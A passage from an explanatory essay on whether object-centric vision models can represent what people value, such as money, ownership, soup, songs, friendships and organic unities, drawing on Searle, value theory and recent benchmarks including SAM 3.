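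For such cases, it may be safer to store what happened and wait to decide whether the object is the same until someone needs an answer. A graph like TIPO's could record that a jeweller melted the ring and cast a new one from the same gold. An insurer might treat the new ring as a replacement, while the grandmother might accept it as hers because of the gold. The robot would need to ask her before treating the two rings as one.

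## Which valued things cannot be found by perceptual grouping?

Perceptual grouping sorts the parts of a scene into objects by their appearance, position and motion. Slot-based models can use it to outline a banknote on a table, and trackers can use it to follow the note into a purse. But the note is money because a central bank issued it and people accept it as payment, and neither fact is visible in a photograph of the table.

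### Paper that counts as money

The philosopher John Searle called facts like this institutional facts, because they depend on human institutions, whereas a brute fact, such as the existence of the Earth, does not. He summed up his account in the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debated how well the formula works.

In one of Searle's examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the stones as the boundary. Anyone could step over the stones, so they now work as a boundary only because people collectively accept them as one. Searle calls this a status function, and it typically brings rights and duties. People can have status functions too. Smit and Buekens (2023) give the example of a president, who holds office because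 the country's governing institution recognises them and not because of any physical property.

| | X | Counts as Y | In context C | What grouping could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Printed paper | A means of payment | The issuing country | A rectangle of paper |
| Marriage | Certain spoken words | Getting married | A ceremony with a qualified official | Two people standing together |
| Border | A line of stones | The edge of a territory | The tribe and its neighbours | The stones |
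| Company | Signing and filing papers | Founding a company | A country's company law | People at a desk |

Barry Smith objected that some institutions have no X. Searle had suggested that a magnetic trace on a computer disk could be the X for money in a bank account. Smith replied that the trace is only a record of the money, and Searle accepted the correction. Debts are similar, since someone can owe money without any paper recording it.

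Searle answered that he meant the formula as a reminder, not a definition, and that a status can outlast whatever created it. A promise still binds after the sound of the words has gone, and a company needs no physical form once it exists. Smith (2003), in *John Searle*, argues that this answer causes trouble for Searle's naturalism, his view that institutions grow out of ordinary biological abilities. But both agree that some debts and companies have no physical form, which matters more for a vision model than their dispute because it leaves nothing for a mask to cover.

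Even when there is a visible object to outline, it may not be the thing people value. Smith points out that the legal border of West Berlin lay some metres from the Berlin Wall, so a perfect mask of the wall would have put the border in the wrong place.

Smith also objected that something can count as money without being money. Suppose a forger floods Albania with fake dollar bills and everyone there accepts them. According to this line of argument, which *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* discusses, Searle can't separate having a status from merely being treated as having it. Searle replied that people also have preferred criteria for what counts as a dollar bill, and that these take priority over what shopkeepers accept. If he is right, a model that learned only from how people handle the notes could mistake the forgeries for real dollar bills, because it would also need to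 know the criteria.

### What makes something a teapot

A teapot depends less on institutions than a banknote does, since it holds tea whatever people think of it. But what kind of thing it is may still depend on its history. Paul Bloom argued in *Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts* (1996) that people take something to be a teapot if the best explanation of its appearance and possible uses is that somebody set out to make a teapot and succeeded. The philosopher Amie Thomasson holds a related view about what artifact kinds are. In her view, something is a teapot only if its maker had a largely correct idea of what a teapot is and largely succeeded in carrying it out. Other accounts define artifact kinds mainly by function, so that a teapot is something made for brewing tea.

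Some experiments support these views. Gelman and Bloom (2000) found that even three-year-olds were more likely to call a piece of folded newspaper a hat if told that someone had made it on purpose, and to call it newspaper if told that it was an accident. Matan and Carey (2001) described an object that one person had made for tea but another used for watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds tended to call it a teapot, while four-year-olds had no clear preference.

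Other researchers give more weight to shape and current use. Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson (1992) found that people often rejected objects that had the usual function but looked wrong, and accepted some that looked right but lacked the function. Deborah Siegel and Maureen Callanan (2007) found that a new use counted for more when many people had adopted it than when only one person had.

Image models can do well on ordinary artifacts whichever account is right, because on Bloom's account shape is evidence of intention. A spout, a handle and a lid rarely come together by accident. The accounts differ on unusual cases, such as a piece of driftwood that happens to be shaped like a bowl.

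### Two banknotes, one image

For some social facts, appearance gives no evidence at all. The argument has four steps.

1. A camera turns a scene w into an image g(w), and a model computes its answer f(g(w)) from that image.
2. Scene w₁ contains a genuine banknote and scene w₂ a perfect forgery, so the images are the same: g(w₁) = g(w₂).
3. The model's answers are therefore the same too: f(g(w₁)) = f(g(w₂)).
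4. The correct answers differ, so the model is wrong about at least one of the notes.

More training or a larger network would not help, because the argument applies to any function f, including one that divides the image into slots. Starting the slots at random would not help either, because any given answer would be as likely for one scene as for the other.

A high accuracy score could easily hide the problem. If 1 in 10,000 notes that look like this is a forgery, the best a model can do is label them all genuine. It would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every forgery.

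Most forged banknotes differ from genuine ones in their paper or ink, so a better camera or another sensor could expose them. But in 1925 a Portuguese swindler, Artur Alves Reis, came close to producing forgeries with no physical differences from genuine notes. He used forged contracts to persuade the London firm that printed notes for the Bank of Portugal to print 200,000 more for him from the same plates. His notes were false because the bank had never authorised them. Duplicate serial numbers exposed the fraud, but a duplicate shows only that one of the two notes is false, not which one.

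As the serial numbers illustrate, the argument doesn't rule out learning social facts from other evidence, such as a video of where the note came from, the bank's records, or the behaviour of the people who handle it. With each additional source, the model can tell more situations apart. For example, a photograph of a real wedding might match one taken on a film set, but the actors go home separately and no register lists them as married.

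Evidence of who owns an object may still be missing. Smith imagines a painting that changed hands in a room in Amsterdam about a century ago and turned up 90 years later in the new owners' cellar. It took a ten-year investigation to establish that it was theirs. If so, they had owned it all along, although no document recorded this for most of that time.

### Recognising what things are for

In everyday scenes, things with different functions usually look different, so images are much more informative. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,555 multiple-choice questions about 134 videos of indoor spaces. Some questions are about the layout of a room, while others require a model to match a remote control to its television, work out how to operate a device, or diagnose a fault. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 73.8% correctly,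 compared with 25% for guessing.

Questions about operating and repairing devices often depend on the manual. Web search raised GPT-5's score on these questions by up to 8 percentage points, although it lowered its score on questions about faults when the model did little reasoning. Some of the information the model needed was therefore in the manufacturer's instructions and not in the video.

In *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) tried to separate what models see from what they know about names. Three OpenAI models had to choose the right action for part of an object, such as pushing a button or pulling a door. Every prompt in the table gave the type of object. The figures are percentages for 19 objects, and always choosing the most common action would score 53%.

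| Other information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and location of the part | 26 | 26 | 53 |
| Image and name of the part | 74 | 68 | 68 |
| Name of the part, no image | 58 | 63 | 89 |

No model scored above 53% when given the part's exact location, but models could score higher when given its name, even without an image. The name always determined the action in this set, so a model could succeed just by knowing that people push buttons. GPT-5 scored better without the image, though with only 19 objects this may be chance. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model has seen what something is for just because it answers correctly.

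Some functions also depend on who is using a thing and where. A postbox is for sending letters only where there is a postal system, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*. They tested 17 models on 2,000 questions about what objects can be used for. The best model picked exactly the right set of options 18% of the time, compared with 81% to 85% for people. On questions about cultural differences, the best model reached 25%. These models are now well out of date. The researchers also kept revising questions until a model got them wrong, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

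### Owners, friends and strangers

Ownership is a better test of the same-image argument because two identical cups can belong to different people. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) simulated a home in which a father, a mother and their son used 34 objects over a week. Some objects had several owners, and a method had to name every owner of an object and no one else.

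| Information about each object | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Location and appearance | 18.2 |
| Who used it last | 58.8 |
| Who used it most often | 64.7 |
| Usage history, family roles, location and appearance | 57.4 |
| The same, with questions to the family | 98.8 |

Three people can form seven possible sets of owners, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time. Location and appearance improved on that very little. Usage helped a lot, but the near-perfect result depended on asking an average of 28 questions about 34 objects. Without those questions, the full method did worse than naming the most frequent user.

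Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, had more success identifying owners without asking. Their robot records who handles which object, where and when. A language model then infers ownership from these records, counting drinking from a cup as stronger evidence than standing near it. On an invented log of a day in an office, the system answered every ownership question correctly, compared with 33% when it had no records of people using things. On three hours of sitcom footage, it answered 84% of 30 questions correctly. In a real office, the robot found the right object in at least nine out of ten attempts at each of four tasks.

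The system must recognise the same people and objects each time they appear. When the researchers swapped identities at a rate of 50%, accuracy on the sitcom fell to about 50%. Regular use can also be mistaken for ownership. If the grandson used his mother's laptop every day, it would appear from the records to be his.

Past events can leave traces in how people behave, though these may be faint. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people playing the same conversation game. Half the pairs already knew each other. From video with sound, the best model correctly judged whether a pair knew each other 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the average human viewer. The viewers' majority vote was right 71.9% of the time, which is not reliably better than the model. The model was heavily biased towards answering "strangers" and recognised only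 42% of the pairs who knew each other. From transcripts alone, neither people nor models did reliably better than chance.

*PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models rate relationships on features such as how equal and how lasting they are. GPT-5 chose the correct rating out of five 57% of the time on one set of videos and 59% on another. These scores may be too high, because GPT-5 had also drafted the ratings that served as correct answers, and human annotators changed only about a quarter of them. The ratings also describe how a relationship appears, which doesn't reliably show whether, for example, a couple is married.

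### Goals that depend on context

Suppose the family asks the robot to keep the grandmother's banknotes safe, and the central bank then announces that it will withdraw them. The notes haven't physically changed, but if they are her savings, the robot should now take them to a bank to be exchanged. If one of them was a present from her late husband, though, exchanging it would destroy what she values.

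Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses how a wider or narrower environment can affect an agent's goal, as when a system built to advise a country on its economy has to advise one household. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent could simulate whether taking the new context into account would make its original goal easier to achieve. This might help a robot deal with someone's savings, but only if it already knew that the banknotes were savings and not a keepsake.

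Social context can also change what a concept covers. Pärnpuu's example is "person", which in some societies once excluded slaves. A machine could learn how people used the word by observing how they spoke and whom they allowed to vote. But if it took its values from that usage, it would also adopt the injustice. Following an idealised definition instead could produce results that people find alien, and Pärnpuu doesn't settle which would be better.

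### Would a good predictor represent money as a thing?

A model good enough at predicting people would probably still have to learn about common institutions such as money and marriage, because they affect so much of what people do. For example, people pick up a banknote from the pavement and leave a receipt of the same size, so the model has to treat the two differently. This argument is less convincing for facts that nobody has discovered. While everyone in Smith's Albania accepts the fake dollars, a model can predict every purchase without representing them as fake. It would need the difference only to predict what happens when someone takes them to an American bank.

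The model might not represent money as a separate thing. Searle says that when he is alone in his room, it contains a citizen, an employee, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, but only one object. On his view, a slot for the piece of paper could include the information that it is money, and a marriage could be a relation between two people's slots. A bank account is harder to represent this way because it has no piece of paper to which a model could attach the information. The economist Tony Lawson disagrees with Searle and holds that social objects are real, not just further facts about ordinary ones.

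Suppose the grandmother and her grandson share an account that starts with 100 euros. After she has spent a euros and he has spent b, the bank accepts a payment only if it is no more than 100 − a − b. One model stores the balance as a single number. Another stores a with its description of the grandmother and b with its description of the grandson, and calculates the balance at each payment. Both correctly predict whether the bank will accept a payment, but only the first has an entry for the account. An engineer who wanted to connect the request "look after my savings" to the second model would find only the amount each person had spent.

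The first arrangement would be easier to extend if a third relative got a card, because the model would only have to subtract that person's spending from the same number. Training on many different households might therefore lead a model to use this arrangement, but a model can predict accurately without it.

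## Are the things people value always objects?

People treat a bank account as a thing with an owner and a balance, even though it has no body that a camera could detect. Many other things people value are even less like objects. The family in the kitchen cares about the soup, the singing, the grandmother's friendships and whether anyone is in pain, none of which is a solid body with a boundary.

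### Do things have value, or only facts about them?

Philosophers call anything that has value a value bearer. They disagree about what can be one, particularly for final value, which is the value something has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists properties, facts and states of affairs among the candidates. A state of affairs is a way things might be, such as the grandmother being free of pain, and a fact is a state of affairs that actually holds. W. D. Ross thought that only facts could have final value, so on his view a beautifully enamelled frying pan has none, though it may be good that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life.

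*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) argues that concrete things can have final value too. Its best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may value the dress because it was hers, without regarding it as useful for anything, even for feeling close to her. The paper makes the same claim about Napoleon's hat and a wilderness untouched by humans. The grandmother's wedding ring seems to be another case.

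Someone on Ross's side can translate these examples by saying that the value belongs to a state of affairs, namely that a dress that belonged to Diana exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation, because if the dress's existence is good, it is good because the dress is valuable. They also doubt that there is one right translation. It may be good that the dress exists, or that it goes on existing now that it does, or it may only be bad for someone to destroy it on purpose. An admirer could also cherish the dress without thinking that its existence makes the world better.

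One motive for translating the value of things into the value of states of affairs is that values are easier to add up if everything that has value is of the same sort. Another is the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting. People who prefer an apple to an orange usually prefer eating the apple, which is a state of affairs. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that people also respond to value by cherishing, protecting and respecting, and that they often cherish or protect things.

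The two readings could lead a household robot to act differently. If it concluded that the grandmother values owning a ring with a history, it might see a reason to help her acquire more such rings, whereas if it concluded that she values the ring itself, it would just look after that one.

Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, defends a version of Ross's view. He points out that it is good for Lucy to be pleased, but that this goodness can't be Lucy's own value, because her value doesn't change with her mood. He also argues that accepting both kinds of value bearer leads to double counting. If Linus is valuable because he is kind, it must also be good that Linus is kind, and the world would contain two goods where there seemed to be one.

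The point about Lucy is persuasive and shows that things can't be the only value bearers. The double-counting argument is weaker, because someone who accepts both kinds of value bearer could treat one value as derived from the other and leave derived values out of the sum. Tucker allows that persons have a dignity that doesn't come in amounts and that nobody has to produce more of. So even on his view, a system that represented only how good states of affairs are would miss something about persons.

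Learned objects are useful on either view, since a system can't check whether the grandmother is free of pain without picking her out. But a list of objects that doesn't record how they are doing would leave out much of what people value.

### Soup and clean water

English grammar separates stuff from countable things. "Vase" is a count noun, so people can ask for three vases, but "sand" is a mass noun, and "three sands" sounds wrong. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (Lee and Papafragou, 2026) describes an experiment by Barner and Snedeker in which people compared the number of stones when asked "Who has more stones?" but the amount of stone when asked "Who has more stone?"

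Goals about soup usually concern the amount. If someone ladles the soup from a pot into four bowls, there are four portions but the same amount of soup. Two half-litres of soup combine to make a litre, whereas putting two chairs together doesn't make a larger chair.

Infants find it harder to keep track of substances such as sand than of objects. Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) showed eight-month-olds piles of sand and solid objects that looked like them. The infants seemed to know how many solid objects should be behind a screen, but not how many piles of sand. Children later learn to apply words such as "oatmeal" by material rather than shape, since oatmeal takes the shape of its container. According to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects*, this habit develops later than naming solid things by shape and is less robust.

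Many image data sets also separate "things" from "stuff". *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2019) sets out a common convention for labelling every pixel. Each thing gets its own mask, while all the stuff of one kind in a picture shares a mask, so two bowls get two masks but two puddles of water get one. The convention fits the grammar well, but a mask gives only an area in the picture, and the family wants to know how many people the soup will feed. From above, a wide pot with an inch of soup in it can look much like a full one.

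Tests of object-centric models often leave out "stuff", meaning regions without a definite shape, such as sea and sand. Venkatesh and colleagues excluded it from SpelkeBench, which is reasonable for a test of what moves together. Separating the sea from the beach doesn't raise a model's FG-ARI score if the annotators treated both as background.

In Slot Attention, a slot can cover the soup, just as slots often cover walls. But if the soup is poured from the pot into four bowls, a model might use four slots for it, and nothing in its training requires their amounts to add up to what was in the pot. This gap is probably easier to fill than most, because engineers can measure the amount of soup with a depth camera or a scale. It is harder to see whether water is clean, but a chemical test can determine that without anyone deciding where one body of water ends and the next begins.

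### Songs and pains

Events divide in a similar way. Lee and Papafragou distinguish bounded events, such as folding a handkerchief, from unbounded ones, such as waving it. Folding has distinct stages and a natural end, while waving can stop at any moment. They argue that people treat both objects and bounded events as individuals because the parts of each must be arranged in a certain way.

To test this, they showed people a picture or a video, then a version cut into four parts with the middle two swapped. People noticed the swap more often in objects, such as a vase, than in substances, such as clay, and more often in bounded events than in unbounded ones. In another test, people glimpsed two different parts of the same picture and had to say whether the parts were identical. They correctly said the parts were different 77% of the time for objects and 55% for substances.

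Native speakers of English and Mandarin showed the same pattern, although Mandarin grammar doesn't separate count nouns from mass nouns. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, but how well they knew it made no difference to their results. This is decent evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on English grammar. Lee and Papafragou stress that it is still a distinction in how people think of things, because someone can see the same heap as a sandcastle or as some sand.

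A song is bounded in this sense because swapping the middle two quarters of its tune would spoil it. But the minutes of a steady pain are interchangeable, and its intensity and duration matter most. It makes little difference whether an hour of pain with a short lull was one episode or two, so a system that counted episodes would be measuring the wrong thing.

A system has to find where bounded events begin and end. In their Event Segmentation Theory, Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people perceive a boundary when they can no longer predict well what comes next. The detector in *Online Generic Event Boundary Detection* (2025) uses this principle. It learns to predict frames that fit the current event, then marks a boundary where its prediction errors rise.

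Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, use a similar signal to decide what a robot should remember. A pretrained video model describes the last few frames with D numbers. If z_d is one of these numbers, and μ_d and σ_d are its mean and standard deviation over the recent past, the surprise at time t is

s(t) = (1/D) Σ |z_d − μ_d| / σ_d.

A number that has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2 adds 3 to the surprise score when it jumps to 16. The robot stores a short clip at each high peak in surprise, or about 1.3 clips a minute. It correctly answered 79.6% of questions about its past with these clips and 71.1% without them. Storing the same number of clips at regular intervals gave 76.1%, so more than half of the improvement came from having clips at all.

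Surprise is also an imperfect guide to what people value. The start of a pain might produce a peak in surprise, if the pain showed at all, but the next hour would produce little because each moment resembles the one before. The robot would store the start of the pain but might store nothing about how long it lasted.

### Whose boundaries?

*Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that takes both video and text, on ten-second clips in which several people had marked event boundaries. It also tested a simpler method that compares frames before and after a given moment. For example, if frames on the same side of the moment have an average similarity of 0.9 and frames on opposite sides have 0.3, the difference of 0.6 suggests a boundary. In the middle of an event, the difference would be close to 0.

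In the table, precision is the share of predicted boundaries that match a human one, recall is the share of human boundaries that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. A predicted boundary counts as a match if it is within 5% of the clip's length (about half a second) of a human one.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.850 | 0.554 | 0.671 |
| Frame similarity alone | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.717 |
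| Frame similarity, then Gemini | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.745 |

The best method trained on human boundaries scored 0.796. Gemini is now an old model, so newer ones may miss fewer boundaries. But these scores are generous, because Kang and colleagues followed the standard practice of comparing each prediction with the annotator it matched best.

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.294, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate study, ten people judged 100 proposed boundaries in long first-person videos. Gemini's agreement with the majority was 0.394, while each person's agreement with the others averaged 0.415. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.721 on the boundaries where all ten people gave the same answer. It therefore differed from people mostly where they disagreed with one another, and in those cases there may be no correct boundary to learn.

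Part of the disagreement is about scale. *EventLens* (2026) divides videos into three nested levels: phases, events and atomic actions. In the kitchen, these might be the family's evening together, a song and a single clap. The grandmother may value the whole evening, while a grandchild remembers one song. *MEV* (2026), a video data set, uses written rules for what counts as one event and leaves out videos whose events couldn't be named consistently or located reliably. This produces cleaner labels, but a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles the vague events that the rules exclude.

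### Friendship and equality

Researchers often represent relations with a scene graph, in which each node is an object and each labelled link is a relation between two objects. A cup on a table becomes (cup, on, table). *Neural Motifs*, by Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2018), reports that over 90% of the relations in Visual Genome, a large set of labelled photographs, are about position or possession, including having a part or wearing something. These relations matter for a robot fetching a cup, but they leave out most of what people value in one another.

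Two friends remain friends when they are in different cities, but a graph of the scene in either city would have no link showing their friendship. FriendBench showed that models often fail to recognise that two people know each other even when both are in view. A single link labelled "friend" would also omit the friendship's history, which may be much of what the two people care about. An engineer could give the friendship its own entry, recording when it began and what the friends have done together. The system could then follow the friendship over time, even though it is not an object in any picture.

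Equality depends more on a comparison between people than on a link between them. Suppose two grandchildren get five sweets each, or one gets eight and the other two. The total is ten either way, and someone who cares about equality will prefer the first arrangement. Nothing about either child alone explains that preference. But if each child has a slot that records their number of sweets, the system already has the information it needs and only has to compare the two numbers.

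Scene graphs can also help with events. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes a method that builds a graph for each frame of a video and treats a change in the graph as an event only if the new state persists in later frames, which removes many tracking errors. Moving a mug from the table into a bowl becomes (place, white mug, inside(blue bowl)). The method would probably detect the grandmother putting her ring in a box. It could easily miss a song, because once the children stop singing, everything in the room may be as it was before.

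Gorlo and colleagues point out that existing scene-graph memories describe what is in the world and sometimes how it changes, but lack a separate record of the events needed to answer a question like "who dropped the vase?" Their robot adds its surprising clips to such a graph as an extra layer. A clip of the song could be stored there even if the singing didn't change any object.

### Welfare, species and ecosystems

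Some values, such as total welfare, concern a whole population. A system can calculate total welfare by adding up how well each person's life is going, if it has the right list of people. It can still overcount by including groups as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which should total 60. If a system also counts each pair of goods as a further good, it adds 30, 40 and 50, for a total of 180.

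A model that represents both wholes and parts, with entries for each grandchild and for the group, could count the same value twice. To avoid double counting, philosophers who think that values can be added together have looked for basic value bearers, and they include only these in the sum. On Michael Zimmerman's proposal, roughly, a state has basic value if it is valuable and none of its parts are. A system can apply this rule only after someone has decided which states are valuable.

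Some people also value animal species and wildernesses for their own sake, according to an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The value of a species doesn't seem to be just the value of its members. A marsh with 50 birds of each of two species has as many birds as one with 100 of a single species, but someone who cares about species may have a reason to prefer the first. A species can also outlive every animal now in it, if they leave descendants.

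Software can detect that a species is in danger without a mask or entry for the species itself. It can identify the animals in photographs and estimate how many of each kind remain, and an estimate close to zero is a warning. Ecosystems are harder to track because they also depend on how their water, plants and animals affect one another. A zoo and a botanical garden could between them hold a complete list of species from a marsh that no longer exists.

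Even those connections may not capture what people value about a wilderness. The wilderness in Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's example has value because no human has touched it. A restored forest might have the same species and water flows but lack that history.

### Wholes worth more than their parts

The marsh may be an example of what the philosopher G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, Moore thought that consciousness of a beautiful object could be very valuable, although the object and consciousness each had little or no value alone. C. D. Broad observed that two tunes can each be pleasing but sound terrible together.

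Ross gave an example in which adding up separate values goes wrong. Suppose one person is good and another is bad, and only one of them is happy. Ross thought it better for the good person to be the happy one. But if goodness is worth 3, happiness is worth 2, and badness and unhappiness are worth nothing, the total is 5 whichever person is happy.

| | Good person | Bad person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
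| The good person is happy | 3 + 2 | 0 + 0 | 5 |
| The bad person is happy | 3 + 0 | 0 + 2 | 5 |

The sums are equal whatever numbers we choose, because both arrangements contain the same goodness and the same happiness. For a similar reason, the toy network in the first section failed to record which fruit was red. Slots solve that problem for fruit, and they could correctly record who is good and who is happy. But the system loses this information if it then adds up the value of each property separately.

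In Moore's case, a list of objects can leave out what matters. The grandmother and the singing children might each have a perfect slot, whether she has fallen asleep or is listening with delight. Unless the slots also recorded whom she was listening to, the system would miss most of the difference between the two scenes.

Not everyone accepts organic unities. Fred Feldman, for instance, argues that the value of a whole world is the sum of the basic values in it. Someone who agrees with him could count the grandmother's enjoyment of the song as a single basic good and add it to the others. But that good is a state of affairs involving several people and a song, so the system would need to represent it in addition to the objects in the room. The two sides disagree about whether values can simply be added, but on either view a list of people and things is not enough.

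### Could one principle find them all?

A single principle for finding objects, events and attributes would be convenient. Brady and colleagues hope that interaction asymmetry is such a principle, and cite growing evidence that people learn different kinds of concept in similar ways, but they have tested it only on objects.

Lee and Papafragou's results give the idea some support, because people seem to respond to structure in both objects and bounded events. But the results also suggest that a principle based on internal structure would miss soup and steady pain, which have little structure but still matter to people.

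Another problem is that Brady and colleagues' definition puts every latent variable in exactly one slot. Suppose two children sing two verses, and a variable describes what each child does in each verse.

| | First verse | Second verse |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | a₁ | a₂ |
| Younger child | b₁ | b₂ |

Grouping the variables by row gives a slot for each child, and grouping them by column gives a slot for each verse. The variable a₁ can't be in both the older child's slot and the first verse's slot. A model of this kind could therefore have slots for the children or the verses, but not both. The same conflict arises between a ring and the colour gold, if the ring's colour has to belong to one or the other. Researchers could train one model for objects and another for events, but they would then need a way to connect the two, which the theorems don't provide.

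In *HCLSM*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) tried to build objects, events and relations into a single model. The model has slots for objects, a detector for moments of change, and a network that passes information between slots. They trained it on videos of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. The detector found two or three events in each 16-frame clip, such as the robot touching the block.

The other parts worked less well. The model used all 32 of its slots on a scene with three objects and spread each object over about ten of them. A separate table meant to record which objects cause changes in others ended up empty. The network's own links between slots might contain some of that information, but Jaber and Jaber haven't checked them against the real causes.

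Another version, trained without the decoder that pushes each slot to reconstruct its own region, had a lower prediction error (0.002 compared with 0.008), but its slots didn't separate the scene into regions. The study covers one task, and only two of its four training runs finished, so it gives little evidence about what a combined model could eventually do.

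## Does learning from language give a model human objects?

People have words for rings, soup, songs and friendships, so a vision model trained with language might learn divisions that appearance and movement don't reveal. Engineers can train such a model on whole pictures with captions, or on masks that each have a name.

### From captions to regions

CLIP, the model that OCCAM used to classify masked regions, learned from whole pictures. Its training data were 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each text. Training takes N pairs at a time and scores every picture against all N texts. If sᵢⱼ is the score for picture i and text j, the model minimises

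−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

for every picture, and does the same in the other direction for every text.

Suppose there are two image-caption pairs. A photograph of the grandmother at the stove scores 5 with its own caption, "woman stirring soup", and 3 with the other caption, "dog on a beach". Its own caption's share of the total is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) = 0.88, and training pushes that share towards 1. Recognising the soup is enough to achieve this. Training does little to make the model represent the ring unless captions mention rings, and it never requires the model to locate anything.

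*GroupViT* (2022) learns to divide images into regions through similar training. The model sorts patches into a few groups, in a similar way to Slot Attention, and compares the average of the groups with the caption. After training, a user can label each group by matching it to a name from a list. Although the model was trained without masks, its regions overlapped the correct ones by 52.3% on average on PASCAL VOC, but only 22.4% on PASCAL Context. One reason for the drop is that PASCAL Context includes ground and road, which captions seldom mention. Another is that the model misnamed some regions it had grouped correctly. PASCAL Context also has 59 categories instead of 20, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from what captions leave out.

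Captions give a model little reason to separate things of the same kind. "Children singing in a kitchen" fits a picture of three children equally well whether the model represents them as one object or three.

### How SAM 3 answers a phrase

SAM 3 learns from masks labeled with names. Given a short noun phrase such as "red apple", it outlines every red apple in the picture. According to *SAM 3*, the model's image and text encoders first go through CLIP-style training on 5.4 billion pictures with text. A fusion encoder then adds information from the phrase to the picture's features, and a decoder searches the result with 200 learned vectors called object queries. Each query produces a box, a mask and an estimated probability that the object it found fits the phrase.

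A separate output, the presence token, estimates whether the picture contains anything that fits. SAM 3 multiplies the two probabilities:

P(query fits) = P(query fits, given that something does) × P(something does)

SAM 3 multiplies each query's score by a separate estimate of whether the object is present, and keeps proposals that score at least 0.5. If a query gives a ring 0.9, the final score is 0.81 when the presence estimate is 0.9, but 0.45 when that estimate is 0.5, in which case SAM 3 returns nothing. The engineers separated the estimates because deciding whether something is present can require the whole picture, while outlining it depends on local detail.

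### Where the labels came from

People and models produced SAM 3's training labels together. One model wrote captions and another extracted noun phrases from them. An early version of the system proposed masks for each phrase. Annotators then judged whether each mask was good and whether the masks covered every instance, and corrected the failures by hand.

At first, people did all the checking. Later, language models trained on their answers took over much of it, which cut the average time per phrase from 50 seconds to 23 in one test. The models agreed with the majority of the other annotators about masks 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for individual people. The models are therefore good at reproducing the majority's conventions, and their use spreads those conventions through large datasets. The main training set has 52 million masks, and a second set, which no person checked, has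 1.4 billion.

The engineers also used Wikidata, a public database, to build an ontology of 22.4 million entries. About 11 million of these are for humans, 1.7 million are for insects and crustaceans, and 486 are for home appliances, so the counts reflect what contributors chose to record more than what people use every day. The 17 top-level categories include food and materials but not events or relationships.

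This ontology helped to choose pictures and to supply phrases that don't apply to them, which might include "tabby cat" for a picture of a gray Siamese cat. In a smaller training run, adding 30 such phrases per picture raised the model's score for judging presence from 0.44 to 0.68. Learning what a word excludes therefore made a large difference, and the ontology determined many of those exclusions.

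### Scores against people

SA-Co, the benchmark released with SAM 3, contains 207,000 phrases, many of them paired with pictures they don't describe. The presence score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The mask score is an F1 averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. The main score is the presence score multiplied by the mask score. The table gives averages over the seven parts of SA-Co/Gold, the portion of the benchmark on which the engineers also measured human performance.

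| | Presence | Masks | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, the best earlier system | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

When the language models that checked the training labels also checked SAM 3's answers, its score rose to 62.3, closing nearly half of the gap.

Systems from 2026 have each improved on parts of the task. *Falcon Perception* (2026) describes a model that processes words and image patches in a single network from the first layer. It scored 68.0 for masks, against 62.3 for SAM 3 on the same version of the measure, but only 0.64 for presence. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) turned an image generator into a segmentation model, with a language model to judge whether each phrase applied. It had the best result among models not trained on SA-Co data. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) mainly makes tracking faster,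 by following up to 16 objects at once.

### A preference for nouns

SAM 3 works much better with phrases that name a thing than with phrases that describe it in other ways. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, tested it on pictures that all contained what the phrase described. The table shows how often the model returned anything, as a median across test sets.

| What the phrase is about | Example | Pictures with an answer |
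|---|---|---|
| What a thing is | A named category | 99% |
| How light meets a surface | "Mirror" | 91% |
| How a thing relates to its surroundings | "Camouflaged object" | 2% |
| Where lines and shapes run | "Edges" | 0% |

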